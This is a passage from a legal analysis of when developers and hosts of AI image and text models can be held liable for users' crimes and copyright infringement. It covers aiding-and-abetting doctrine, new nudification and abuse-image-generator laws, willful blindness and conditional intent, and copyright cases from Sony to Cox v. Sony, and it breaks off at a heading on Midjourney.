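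*Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) was also a civil suit, but the Court applied the criminal standard. Mexico alleged that American gun makers kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to cartel traffickers. A federal statute protects gun makers from most suits over the criminal misuse of guns, with an exception for makers who knowingly break gun sales laws. Mexico therefore tried to show that the makers had aided and abetted the dealers' illegal sales.

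The Court was again unanimous. It had little doubt that illegal sales took place and that the makers knew it, but Mexico had not identified any particular illegal sale they had helped with. The makers mostly sold through distributors, and their failure to police dealers was inaction, which rarely counts as aiding. Mexico also objected to military-style guns and to designs with Spanish names, but these appeal to many lawful buyers too.

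General knowledge was not enough for liability in either case because a business that serves all its customers on the same terms has not chosen to join the crimes of a few. The Court reached the opposite result in an older case, *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), where it upheld a drug company's conviction for conspiracy. The company sold a small-town doctor thousands of morphine tablets a month by mail, far more than a medical practice could use, and encouraged him to buy in bulk. It knew about this one buyer's crime and profited from making it larger.

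### A general model, an abuse model and a warned deployer

Suppose a developer knows from testing that its general-purpose image model will sometimes produce prohibited images. Under *Smith & Wesson*, that knowledge would not be enough to establish intent, and the money the developer spent on filters is evidence that it wanted to prevent those images.

A prosecutor could still argue that a hosted image model is more directly involved in the crime than Twitter or a gun maker. Twitter carried messages, but other people committed the attack, and a gun maker has no part in what happens after the sale. The image model makes the illegal picture itself, at the moment of the crime, in response to a request that the developer's system could have refused. Under *Taamneh*, such a close link between the help and the crime makes other evidence of participation easier to accept. But the prosecutor would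 still need some evidence of intent, and a conviction seems unlikely unless someone at the company wanted the abusive users' business.

Suppose someone downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it (trains it further) to produce sexual images of children and advertises it for that use. The advertisement is good evidence of purpose, and supplying the model is an act that furthers the buyers' crimes. The prosecutor still has to prove that some buyer committed a crime with the model, though not necessarily which buyer. If the police seize the model before anyone has used it, the seller has not yet aided any crime. The developer of the original model is not an accomplice merely because a stranger modified and advertised it. Similarly, in copyright law, a promise to help infringers is evidence against the business that made the promise.

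The hardest case arises when the classmate's mother emails the app company the picture and the pupil's name. Suppose a manager reads the email, leaves the account open and lets the pupil make more pictures of the girl. The company now has specific knowledge of a user and of a continuing crime. Its servers keep producing pictures for him, so it is hard to describe leaving the account open as inaction.

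If the manager does not care whether the pupil succeeds, the case resembles the gun shop example that *Rosemond* left undecided. If the manager moves the pupil to a more expensive plan with weaker filters, the case looks more like *Direct Sales*. Prosecutors might also avoid the question by charging the company with knowingly producing or distributing the images. They would then need to prove knowledge rather than purpose, but they would have to persuade a court that the company, and not only the user, had produced or distributed them.

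### Offenses defined by the tool

Some newer laws target the tool itself, so nobody has to connect its supplier to a particular user's crime. The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* contains two such offenses, one for tools that generate child abuse images and one for tools that generate fake intimate images. The Minnesota Legislature's *Prohibition on Nudification Technology* is a civil law. It defines "nudify" as altering or generating an image so that it realistically shows an identifiable person's intimate part that the original did not show.

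| | UK: child abuse image generators | UK: intimate image generators | Minnesota: nudification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden conduct | Making or adapting a thing "for use for creating" abuse images, or facilitating their creation; possessing, supplying or offering such a thing | Making, adapting, supplying or offering a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images" | Allowing a user to access, download or use a service to nudify an image; nudifying one for a user; advertising such a service |
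| Mental state | None named, but "for use" points to the maker's purpose. Suppliers and possessors have a defense if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what the thing was | A reasonable person's view of what the thing is for. Defense of taking "all reasonable steps" to prevent use without consent | None named |
| Who is liable | Makers, modifiers, suppliers and possessors, including companies | Makers, modifiers and suppliers, including companies | Whoever owns or controls the website, app, program or other service, unless nudifying requires technical skill from the user |
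| Maximum penalty | Five years in prison | Three years in prison | $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, plus damages to the person depicted |
| Status | Not in force in late August 2026 | In force since June 29, 2026 | In effect from August 1, 2026; on hold since October 2 |

#### The two British offenses

Under the offense on child abuse images, the seller of the seized model would be guilty even if no buyer had ever made a picture. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information or a service, so the offense can cover a file of model weights as well as a website. According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, the offense extends to Scotland and Northern Ireland as well as England and Wales. Kingsley Napley gave June 29 as the act's starting date, but the official text of *Child sexual abuse image-generators* still marked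 the section as "prospective" in late August.

Suppliers face a stricter rule than makers. A person who sells a model that someone else adapted for abuse cannot plead ignorance if they had cause to suspect this but never checked. This is close to a negligence standard, with the burden of proof on the defendant. The rule applies only if the tool was made or adapted for abuse, so a general-purpose model that occasionally produces an illegal image should fall outside it. The act does not specify how a court should identify the purpose of a model with many uses. Advertisements and the choice of training data would be obvious evidence.

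The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is more explicit about fake intimate images. It treats a tool as made or supplied for creating them if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think it was. A company that sells an app for undressing people in photographs could not defend itself by saying it had hoped customers would use the app on themselves. The maker of a general image editor has a good argument that its product has another purpose. If a court disagreed, the company could still prove that it had taken all reasonable steps to prevent users from creating images without consent, which makes its safeguards directly relevant to guilt.

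Under both offenses, a website that stores a model uploaded by an independent user is not guilty if it did not know what the model was and removed it promptly after finding out. Senior managers can be guilty along with their company, but only if they consented to the offense or connived at it.

#### Minnesota's law

Minnesota legislators heard from women whose friend had made fake sexual images of them and dozens of others. One of the women, Jessica Guistolise, testified that he had used a family photograph from her private Facebook account. The TAKE IT DOWN Act targets the publication of such images, while Minnesota's law forbids companies from providing the service that makes them. The Minnesota bill passed 197 to 1, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

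The exemption for technical skill is meant to cover work done by hand in a program such as Photoshop, but its limits are unclear for downloadable models. A beginner who types one sentence into a phone app is plainly not applying "individualized technological or artistic skill", but a user like Anderegg, who installs extra components and refines his prompts, may well be, and the law would then not apply to the software he used.

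xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect. It objects that the law is a "strict-liability regime with no scienter requirement", scienter being a guilty state of mind, and that it punishes even companies that forbid nudification and enforce their rules. In the Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the state did not argue that the word "allow" requires knowledge. It answered that xAI "cannot play the proverbial ostrich", because by the company's own account it had suspended 50,000 accounts and sent over 70,000 reports to the national center for missing children in 2026 alone.

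The figures prove general knowledge of misuse, which was not enough for aiding-and-abetting liability in *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson*. Those cases do not defeat the law, because a legislature can make a business liable for less than aiding and abetting requires. The figures alone are also poor evidence of carelessness, since a company that looks harder for abuse will report more of it.

The constitutional dispute over Minnesota's law is unresolved. The US Justice Department filed in support of xAI (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). In September a trial judge refused to block the law, finding that xAI had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm. The Eighth Circuit then put the law on hold during the appeal (MPR News, 2026, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*). Its order was one sentence long and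 gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals*), so it is a poor guide to whether states may impose liability without fault.

### Should a supplier's guilt require purpose?

Supporters of a purpose requirement can point out that the same abilities in an image model serve lawful and criminal ends. A model that can draw bodies accurately is useful to medical illustrators and to abusers. If general knowledge were enough for guilt, developers would reduce their legal risk by never measuring their failure rates.

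Fair warning is another reason to require intent, because people should be able to tell in advance whether they are committing a crime. A supplier always knows whether it is trying to help abusers, but it can't know in advance which of a million requests will get past its filters. Under Minnesota's law, which has no such requirement, a well-run service that missed 100 requests could owe up to $50 million in civil penalties, although the attorney general may ask for less.

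The severity of punishment matters too. An accomplice to a crime faces the same sentence as the person who commits it, so an engineer convicted of aiding the production of abuse images could face at least five years in prison. That would be harsh for someone who set a filter's cutoff too high, though it is easy to defend for someone who wanted the images to exist.

The main objection to requiring intent is that it leaves careless suppliers untouched. A manager who launches an undressing app without testing it does not intend for users to victimize their classmates, and may not even know that they will. Prosecuting users does not fully close this gap. In its brief, Minnesota points out that a prosecutor needs a user who is identifiable and within reach of the state's courts, and cites testimony that more than half of victims do not know who made the images. The state compares acting only against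 distribution to setting out buckets in a flooding room instead of stopping the leak.

This is a good argument for regulating suppliers, but a weaker one for convicting them as accomplices. Minnesota's penalties are civil, so the objection about prison does not apply to them. The British intimate-image offense does carry a prison sentence, but a supplier that took all reasonable steps has a defense.

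Legislatures can also create a lesser crime for a less culpable state of mind. The *Model Penal Code* requires purpose for accomplices, though its drafters considered including some people who knowingly gave substantial help. New York also requires intent for accomplices, but it has a separate offense of criminal facilitation, a misdemeanor in its basic form. It covers a person who believes they are probably helping someone who intends to commit a crime, and who provides the means for what turns out to be a felony. A manager who read the mother's email and kept serving the pupil might fit that description. A developer who knew only the model's failure rate probably would not, because it had no belief about any particular user.

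## Conscious risk-taking and deliberate ignorance

A company seldom gets a warning as clear as the mother's email. More often, an employee has an unconfirmed suspicion. Suppose the developer in the classmate example serves hundreds of app companies. An engineer notices that one company's app sends many school photographs with requests to remove the clothing, and proposes an audit in which reviewers would open 500 of the app's flagged requests. The safety manager approves the audit but cancels it a week later.

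Whether the manager has done anything punishable depends largely on what the manager was thinking. If the manager never read the engineer's report and was cutting every budget that month, the mistake is negligence at worst. If the manager had already seen several of the images and recognized what they were, the manager had knowledge even without the audit. A manager who only suspected abuse is harder to classify. Depending on the country and the details, lawyers may call this recklessness, conditional intent or willful blindness.

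### Recklessness

Suppose the manager thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the app is producing sexual images of children, but cancels the audit because the reviewers are busy. This manager is reckless because a one-in-five chance of such serious harm is substantial, a busy team is a poor reason for taking that risk, and the manager was aware of the risk and carried on.

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) shows why a court might choose recklessness as the standard. Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, and opened a new account each time she blocked him. One message told her to die. Colorado's courts considered only whether a reasonable person would find the messages threatening, and a jury convicted him. The Supreme Court set the judgment aside, holding that the First Amendment requires proof that the speaker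 had some awareness of how threatening his words were, but that recklessness is enough.

The Court reasoned that people who fear punishment for an honest misjudgment will avoid lawful speech. Requiring a guilty state of mind reduces that fear but lets some dangerous threats go unpunished. Requiring purpose or knowledge would have let more of them go unpunished while protecting little additional lawful speech.

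A man who has a chatbot draft a message to his former partner, then reads and sends it, is in much the same position as Counterman. If he instead lets an AI agent write and send messages he never reads, prosecutors would have to prove he knew the agent might threaten her, perhaps because it had done so before.

Justice Sotomayor would not have settled on recklessness as the standard for threats in general. In a separate opinion, reprinted by FindLaw, she worried about a high school student going to prison for thoughtlessly repeating language from an online forum. *Supreme Court Clarifies "True Threats" First Amendment Exception*, a post on the legal blog Popehat, objects that recklessness just repeats the problems of the reasonable-person standard. The objection has some force, because jurors who find a risk obvious will tend to assume that the defendant saw it too. The problem is smaller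 for a company with written records. If the engineer's report was in the manager's inbox with a reply underneath, jurors would not have to guess whether the manager knew of the risk.

### Conditional intent

German criminal law has no separate category of recklessness. Under section 15 of the Criminal Code, a crime requires intent unless the statute expressly punishes negligence. Intent includes conditional intent, which means seeing a result as possible and accepting it. A person who sees the same risk but seriously trusts that the result will not occur is only negligent.

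Under German law, the manager who sees a one-in-five chance therefore has conditional intent if their attitude is "so be it, we need this customer". If the manager sincerely trusts the filters to catch anything illegal, that is negligence, which German law does not punish for abuse images. An American court could find the manager reckless in both cases, because someone who hopes for the best is still aware of the risk.

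Conditional intent is harder to prove than recklessness, but it has heavier consequences. In Germany, the manager who accepted the risk could be guilty of intentionally helping to create abuse images. The American federal offenses require knowledge, and suspecting a one-in-five chance is well short of knowing.

The manager would not need to know about the pupil or the girl. In BGH (2024), a case from Hamburg, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a helper must accept the central features of the crime, at least conditionally, but does not need a precise idea of it.

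### Willful blindness

Now suppose the manager believes that the app's customers are very probably making abuse images, and cancels the audit so that everyone at the company can truthfully say later that they never knew.

The American test for deliberate ignorance comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011), a patent dispute over deep fryers. The French company SEB had patented a fryer whose outside stays cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one in Hong Kong, where it carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except its cosmetic features. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents but did not tell him about the copying. He found no relevant patent, and Pentalpha began supplying American sellers. SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing those sellers to infringe its patent, a claim that requires the defendant to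 have known of the infringement.

Pentalpha argued that it had not known about the patent. The Court held that willful blindness can take the place of knowledge if the defendant:

1. believed there was a high probability that the fact existed; and
2. took deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

Pentalpha met both conditions. Its president held many US patents and knew that products made for overseas markets usually lack US markings. He could not explain why he had withheld information from the lawyer, and the Court could think of no motive except to create "a claim of plausible deniability".

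The Supreme Court rejected as too weak a lower court's test that required only deliberate indifference to a known risk. The manager who saw a one-in-five chance is therefore not willfully blind. A manager who is nearly sure but never gets around to arranging an audit is not willfully blind either, because doing nothing is not a deliberate action. The *Model Penal Code* is stricter about the second manager, because it treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge, whatever the person does next.

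Cancelling an approved audit is an action, and this audit would very likely have shown whether the flagged requests included any for abuse images. If only one in a hundred did, a random sample of 500 would have had about a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.99^500) of containing at least one such request. The jury would still have to decide why the manager cancelled the audit.

*Global-Tech* was a civil patent case, but the Congressional Research Service read it as setting the standard for all federal criminal cases that involve knowledge.

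### A study of German law by prosecutors and scholars

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, including two prosecutors from Bavaria's central office for cybercrime, worked out what German rules on intent would mean for people who supply image models. As Haimerl (2026) reported for the University of Passau, their study appeared in January 2026, when users had for weeks been flooding X with sexual deepfakes made with Grok.

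The study interprets section 184b of the Criminal Code, which covers child abuse images, together with the general rules on intent (section 15), perpetrators (section 25), and those who instigate or assist a crime (sections 26 and 27). The team's computer scientists wrote a baseline scenario and varied its features, and its prosecutors and legal scholars analyzed each version separately. Their first answers differed in places, and the published findings are the view they agreed on after discussion.

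In the baseline scenario, a user in Germany downloads a general-purpose image model and deliberately creates realistic abuse images with it on his own computer. The developer used state-of-the-art safeguards during training but has no control over the model after the download. Because of those safeguards, the developer is unlikely to be guilty of helping the user.

| Property | Baseline | Effect of changing it |
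|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Original foundation model | If another party has modified it, responsibility for helping shifts mainly to the last modifier. |
| Purpose | General, no mention of nudity | Advertised nudity helps to prove intent. Advertised abuse images show it clearly. |
| Imagery | Realistic | A user who makes artistic images without meaning to spread them commits no crime. The developer cannot know users' plans, so it still runs a risk. |
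| Publication | Download | An app or hosted service can give the developer knowledge of misuse. |
| Geography | Germany | Foreign servers give no protection, because Germany can prosecute these offenses wherever they occur. |
| Terms of use | No ban on abuse images | A ban gives no protection and can be evidence of foresight. |
| Content moderation | State of the art | Missing or outdated moderation can show acceptance of the risk. |
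| Internet access | None | A connected model lets the developer monitor, update or shut it down. |
| Storage | None | Storing images is not a crime until the developer learns of them and fails to act promptly. |
| Sharing | None | Knowingly allowing it can be helping to distribute the images. |
| Selling users' histories | None | Doing so knowingly can make the developer a primary offender. |

#### Missing safeguards as evidence of acceptance

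Conditional intent requires acceptance, which prosecutors can rarely prove directly. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues infer it from the developer's safeguards. If up-to-date moderation reduces the risk to a level criminal law tolerates, the developer has shown that it did not simply accept the abuse. If moderation is missing or outdated, a court may conclude that the developer saw the danger and accepted it. Deciding against countermeasures because of their cost could also count as evidence of acceptance.

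Virginia makes a similar argument in a civil suit over Grok. The state alleges that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature", while the company says it acted promptly to tighten them (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*).

Safeguards can also be missing for innocent reasons. A student who publishes a small image model may never have thought about abuse, which would be negligence and therefore not a crime here. The study partly addresses this by considering technical expertise, since an experienced developer can hardly claim to have trusted that nobody would misuse an image model. But it does not specify what counts as state of the art or what failure rate is tolerable, so a developer that measures a 0.52% failure rate on hostile prompts cannot tell whether that is good enough.

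#### A ban in the terms of use

The study concludes that a clause forbidding abuse images does not protect developers, although many would expect it to. It also concludes that the clause can be used against them, as evidence that they had thought of such images.

A clause forbidding users to generate prohibited content is good evidence that the developer foresaw the risk but poor evidence that it accepted the risk, since forbidding something suggests, if anything, that one does not accept it. Whether the developer enforces the ban is much more informative. A company that closes the accounts of users who break it can cite the closures, while a court may conclude that a company that ignores every violation never meant the ban seriously. Leaving the clause out would not help a developer, because the risk is now so well known that it could hardly deny having foreseen it.

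#### Control and knowledge from hosting

The study recommends hosting for the control it gives, even though a host may also learn of abuse and have to act on it. It reasons that a technically experienced developer often has general knowledge of misuse anyway, so hosting adds control without making the developer much less innocent. This is convincing for general knowledge, but specific knowledge is different, because a developer that only offers downloads will probably never find out about the pupil.

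A less obvious disadvantage of offering downloads is that the study judges safeguards at the moment of download, which may come years after publication. If a researcher deposits an image model in a permanent archive in 2026, someone could download it in 2030, when far better safeguards exist, but the researcher may be unable to change it. The study therefore recommends archives that allow removal in such cases.

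#### Responsibility of the last modifier

Shifting responsibility to whoever last modified a model makes sense if that person removed the filters and republished it, but less so if the last change was harmless, such as compressing the model to run on a phone. The study also calls for comparing what each party contributed, and that comparison should matter more than who came last. The original developer may still be liable if its own work enabled the misuse.

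### How far courts might follow the study

The study is an interpretation of the law by four legal experts, and no court has adopted it. The experts acknowledge that others may disagree and that a conviction would need a prosecutor and judges who shared their view. In January 2026 they knew of no pending criminal case against a provider of generative AI. France has since come closer to such a case. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that the investigation includes suspected complicity in distributing child abuse images. Musk had earlier called the French inquiry politically motivated.

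German courts have dealt with a similar question. In 1998 a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a suspended two-year sentence because customers had reached abuse images through the internet provider. A higher court overturned the conviction the following year, but providers did not get clear rules until 2007.

German law also has a rule for "neutral" acts, meaning ordinary professional conduct that happens to help a criminal. According to the online law journal HRRS, the Federal Court of Justice always treats helping as punishable if the other person's sole aim is to commit a crime and the helper knows this. If the helper only thinks a crime is possible, helping is usually not punishable, unless the helper recognized a very high risk and in effect sided with someone plainly inclined to commit the crime. Schaum and Uhl, in a practice case for law students, equate thinking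 a crime possible with conditional intent. Conditional intent is therefore enough for most helpers, but usually not for a business doing its normal work.

This rule is the best defense for the developer of a general-purpose model with outdated filters. The developer may accept that somebody will misuse the model, but doesn't see a very high risk that any particular user will. Prosecutors could answer that releasing an image model without standard safeguards is not normal business. The manager who kept serving one app's customers while believing they were very probably making abuse images is much closer to the exception.

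### Why an audit can seem dangerous either way

Suppose the manager had let the audit go ahead, and the reviewers had found 40 requests for abuse images among the 500. If the company kept serving the app, a prosecutor could use the reviewers' report to prove knowledge. Developers can fairly complain that courts may punish them for refusing to look, but may also use anything an audit finds against them.

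The best reply is that the report mainly hurts a company that reads it and changes nothing. A developer that cuts off the app and repairs its filters can use the same report to show that it did not accept the risk. This reply is weaker for risks that no repair can remove. Some failures will remain, the developer will have a written record of their rate, and the next victim's lawyer will quote it. Recklessness covers only unjustified risks, but no court has yet said what failure rate is low enough to be justified.

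The case for punishing people who refuse to look also has a weakness. Justice Kennedy, dissenting in *Global-Tech*, wrote that "willful blindness is not knowledge" and that judges should not stretch a statute to cover it. He doubted that a lawyer who avoids learning that a client is lying is as blameworthy as one who knowingly presents the lie, and suggested that blame may depend on a person's reasons for staying ignorant. A developer can have respectable reasons, because reviewers who open 500 requests may read innocent people's private prompts, and the company may have promised its customers that no one would.

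Privacy is a better reason to narrow the audit than to skip it, however, because the reviewers could open only the requests with the highest risk scores. Kennedy's position might not protect the manager either, because he thought a jury could infer actual knowledge from someone's efforts to avoid evidence.

A developer that never looks for abuse may be safer under American criminal law than one whose engineer warned of it. The first developer has no suspicion and no audit to cancel, so its conduct meets neither part of the *Global-Tech* test. That defense is weaker under the German study's analysis, which treats missing moderation as possible evidence of acceptance. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues argue that this work should reveal the risk of abuse images, and that failing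 to do it could itself help to prove intent.

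## Copyright: from reason to know to intent

Until March 2026, American copyright law could hold a company liable on much weaker proof of knowledge than the criminal law of aiding and abetting requires. In some federal courts, a copyright owner only had to show that the company contributed to a customer's copying and had reason to know about it. The Supreme Court then decided that even actual knowledge is not enough, and within months several copyright owners had dropped claims against AI companies.

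The decision concerns contributory infringement, which is liability for helping someone else infringe. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) contrasts it with vicarious liability, which applies to a business that profits directly from an infringement it had the right and ability to stop. Congress wrote neither doctrine into the Copyright Act, so courts have worked out the details. A company that makes an infringing copy itself is a direct infringer and is liable regardless of what it knew.

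Disney and Universal are pursuing all three claims against Midjourney, which runs an image generator. *Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney* (Radel-Cormann, 2025) gives one example from their complaint, the prompt "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie". If the resulting picture infringes, the studios must show either that Midjourney copied Chewbacca or that the user did and Midjourney is responsible for the user's copying.

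### The video recorder, Napster and Grokster

In *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), Universal and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax, a home video recorder, because its owners were copying television programs. Sony knew that some owners would infringe but could not tell which ones. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for Sony. It held that selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", and that recording a program at home to watch later was such a use. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, suggests that the case may have been decided by the testimony of Fred Rogers, a children's television host who was happy for families to record his show.

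Napster, a file-sharing service, knew more about its users than Sony did. The songs passed directly from one user's computer to another's, but Napster kept a central index of their names. In 2001 the Ninth Circuit held that Napster could be liable if it had reasonable knowledge of specific infringing files, knew or should have known that they were available on its system, and failed to act. Napster shut down when it could not comply with the resulting court order.

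Napster's successors, Grokster and StreamCast, designed software without a central index, so they could not see or control what people shared. The Supreme Court ruled against them anyway in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), because they had distributed the software with the aim of promoting infringement. They had courted former Napster users and had not tried to filter out protected songs, and their advertising revenue grew as more people used the software. The Court added that the lack of a filter would not have been enough by itself. The developer of an image model is therefore not a contributory infringer merely because the model has no copyright filter, but the missing filter can support other evidence that the developer wanted infringing customers.

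### Two meanings of "knowledge"

Most contributory infringement cases involved neither a device sold once nor an open invitation to infringe. In those cases, lower courts applied a test from a 1971 decision of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. Under that test, a person was liable if they knew of the infringing activity and induced it, caused it or "materially contributed" to it.

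The courts disagreed about what counted as knowledge. The Second Circuit required only that the defendant "know or have reason to know" of the infringement. A vague awareness that customers might infringe was not enough, but the copyright owner did not have to prove knowledge of particular infringements. The Ninth Circuit required actual knowledge of specific acts of infringement or willful blindness to them.

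Suppose managers at a company that offers an image model read in the newspaper that customers are using it to draw film characters, and nobody looks into it. A New York court could find that the report gave them reason to investigate. In California the company would probably not be liable, because the managers knew of no particular picture and had not deliberately avoided finding one.

### The safe harbor and red-flag knowledge

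The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 gave websites that host users' files a separate defense, one of four safe harbors it created. To qualify, a host must have a reasonable policy for closing the accounts of repeat infringers. It must also promptly remove infringing material when a copyright owner sends a proper notice or when it learns of the infringement in some other way. The host can lose the protection if it profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control, although courts require more control than the power to delete a file.

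Besides actual knowledge, the act covers what lawyers call red-flag knowledge, which a host has if it is "aware of facts or circumstances from which infringing activity is apparent". Courts have held that both kinds must concern specific material, because the act does not require hosts to monitor their services. If an employee opens a gallery picture that still bears a film studio's watermark, that is probably a red flag. An employee's remark in an internal email that half the gallery looks copied is not, because it does not identify any picture.

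Midjourney has tried to use this system in its defense. According to Graphic Policy's *Disney and Universal vs Midjourney takes its next steps* (2025), the company argued that it could not know which users were infringing, because people can have lawful reasons to draw characters from popular culture. It said the studios should have sent notices identifying specific images and the addresses where they appeared.

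That argument makes sense for pictures in a public gallery but is weak for generating them, because removing one picture of Chewbacca doesn't prevent the next user from asking for another. The company may still learn from a notice that its model reproduces the character. But the statute was written for hosts, and its takedown procedure does not require anyone to change a model.

### What OpenAI had reason to know

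In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein of the Southern District of New York applied the New York standard to ChatGPT in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation*. The New York Times, eight regional newspapers and the Center for Investigative Reporting had sued OpenAI and Microsoft, mainly for direct infringement. The publishers also claimed contributory infringement, in case the court decided that users were the ones who copied the articles by prompting for them.

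OpenAI and Microsoft asked the judge to dismiss this second claim. He had to assume that the publishers' allegations were true, and he found that they supported at least constructive knowledge. The publishers alleged that:

- the companies knew they were training models on copyrighted articles and knew of the publishers' rights in them;
- widely publicized reports described users getting the models to reproduce protected text;
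- OpenAI representatives had spoken of disagreements within the company about copyright;
- the Times had told the companies that their tools infringed its work;
- the companies knew that copying on such a scale would inevitably lead the models to display protected text to users.

The Times's warning is the strongest item on the list, and the judge treated it as support for actual knowledge. Most of the others would apply to any large developer that trained on news articles and read the press. Under this standard, a developer could hardly avoid having "reason to know", so a lawsuit would depend on whether users had infringed.

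The publishers had good evidence on that point, including more than 100 pages of sample outputs from the Times alone. By contrast, Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains that a judge in California dismissed music publishers' contributory and vicarious claims against Anthropic, with permission to try again, because the music publishers had alleged only that unidentified users might ask for lyrics.

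#### Why a chatbot differs from a video recorder

OpenAI and Microsoft also relied on *Sony*, since ChatGPT has an enormous number of lawful uses. Judge Stein rejected this defense for three reasons. Courts had usually decided such questions on a full record of evidence. He read *Sony* and *Grokster* as not limiting claims based on material contribution. Two facts also set ChatGPT apart from the Betamax.

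Sony's contact with its customers ended at the sale, while OpenAI has an ongoing relationship with its users because it answers every prompt. The Betamax also came without any films, whereas the publishers alleged that OpenAI had built its models from their articles. Here the judge drew on *Kalem v. Harper Brothers* (1911), in which a film company made an unauthorized film of the novel *Ben-Hur* and sold it for showing in theaters. The company was liable for the showings because it had supplied the work as well as the means of infringing.

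### *Cox v. Sony*

Eleven months later, the Supreme Court removed much of the basis for this reasoning in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Cox was an internet provider. In 2013 and 2014, record companies sent it more than 163,000 notices that subscribers were sharing songs illegally, identifying each connection by its internet address. Cox had a 13-step policy that began with warnings and could end in disconnection. Over those two years, it disconnected 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for nonpayment.

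Because Cox had not reasonably carried out a policy against repeat infringers, it could not use the safe harbor. A jury found it liable for contributory and vicarious infringement of 10,017 works and awarded about $1 billion, slightly less than $100,000 per work. The Fourth Circuit, an appeals court in Virginia, threw out the vicarious claim but upheld the contributory one. It pointed to evidence that Cox had traced repeated infringement to particular accounts and kept serving them to avoid losing revenue.

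The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision on March 25, 2026. Justice Thomas wrote for seven justices that a service provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended people to use the service that way. A copyright owner can prove this intent in two ways:

1. **Inducement.** The provider actively encouraged infringement through specific acts, as Grokster did by marketing its software to former Napster users.
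2. **A service tailored to infringement.** The service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

Cox had done neither. It had discouraged infringement, though weakly, and internet access has many lawful uses. Cox was not liable for knowing that a particular subscriber would infringe and failing to disconnect them. The Court thus rejected material contribution as a separate ground for liability, which made most of the dispute between New York and California about what counts as knowledge irrelevant.

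Ochoa objects that the majority treated a service like a product. Sony could do nothing about a Betamax it had already sold, but a service provider can learn that a particular customer is infringing and must then decide whether to keep them. The objection is even stronger for a hosted model, because the company can refuse a single request without losing the customer.

#### Justice Sotomayor's objection

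Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had narrowed the law unnecessarily. She would have kept liability for aiding and abetting, requiring the same intent as *Taamneh*. In her view, a court can sometimes infer that intent if a defendant acts while substantially certain of the result.

The record companies failed this test because their notices identified only an internet connection. Cox could not tell which member of a household had shared the songs, or whether a neighbor had used the Wi-Fi. It knew even less about who was using a connection in a university residence. An AI company, however, can usually connect a prompt to an account. If a studio complained about an account that requested stills from its films every day, and the company kept supplying them, Sotomayor's approach might well lead to liability, but the majority's would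 not unless the company had also encouraged the user.

She also argued that the majority had made the safe harbor obsolete. Providers had a reason to disconnect repeat infringers as long as they risked liability for keeping them connected. IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Reverses $1 Billion Verdict, Rules Cox Not Contributorily Liable* (2026) quotes her as saying that the decision "dismantles the statutory incentive structure" Congress created. The majority replied that the safe harbor only provides defenses and cannot create a duty.

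The majority's reply is a plausible reading of the statute, but it does not answer her point about incentives. That point is strongest for companies like Cox that only carry traffic. Ochoa expects websites that host files to keep honoring takedown notices, because the safe harbor also protects them from direct and vicarious liability, neither of which depends on intent. The loss is smaller for AI companies, since it was never clear that the safe harbor covered generated output.

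### AI cases after *Cox*

OpenAI soon asked Judge Stein for judgment on the contributory claim. The Times dropped that claim and proposed a new one against Microsoft, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI*. It alleged that Microsoft had built a computing platform exclusively for OpenAI and designed it for training on copyrighted works, which would make it a service tailored to infringement. The new claim concerned OpenAI's own copying during training, not the conduct of ChatGPT's users.

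In August 2026 Judge Stein refused to let the Times and the Daily News add new contributory claims against Microsoft because they had not shown good cause for amending their complaints. He therefore did not decide whether a custom-built platform can count as tailored. He also dismissed their old claims over users' infringement with prejudice, so they cannot bring them again. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*, he dismissed the technology publisher Ziff Davis's contributory claims about newer models, including GPT-5, without prejudice, which leaves it able to bring those claims again.

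The publishers gave up before any court could consider Judge Stein's comparison with *Ben-Hur*. An ongoing relationship with users can no longer distinguish ChatGPT from the Betamax, because Cox had such a relationship too. But Cox's service did not itself contain songs, and the Supreme Court did not consider a provider that supplies both the protected work and the means of copying it. The argument that ChatGPT's provider supplies both now seems more useful for a claim of direct infringement.

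#### Midjourney and the studios

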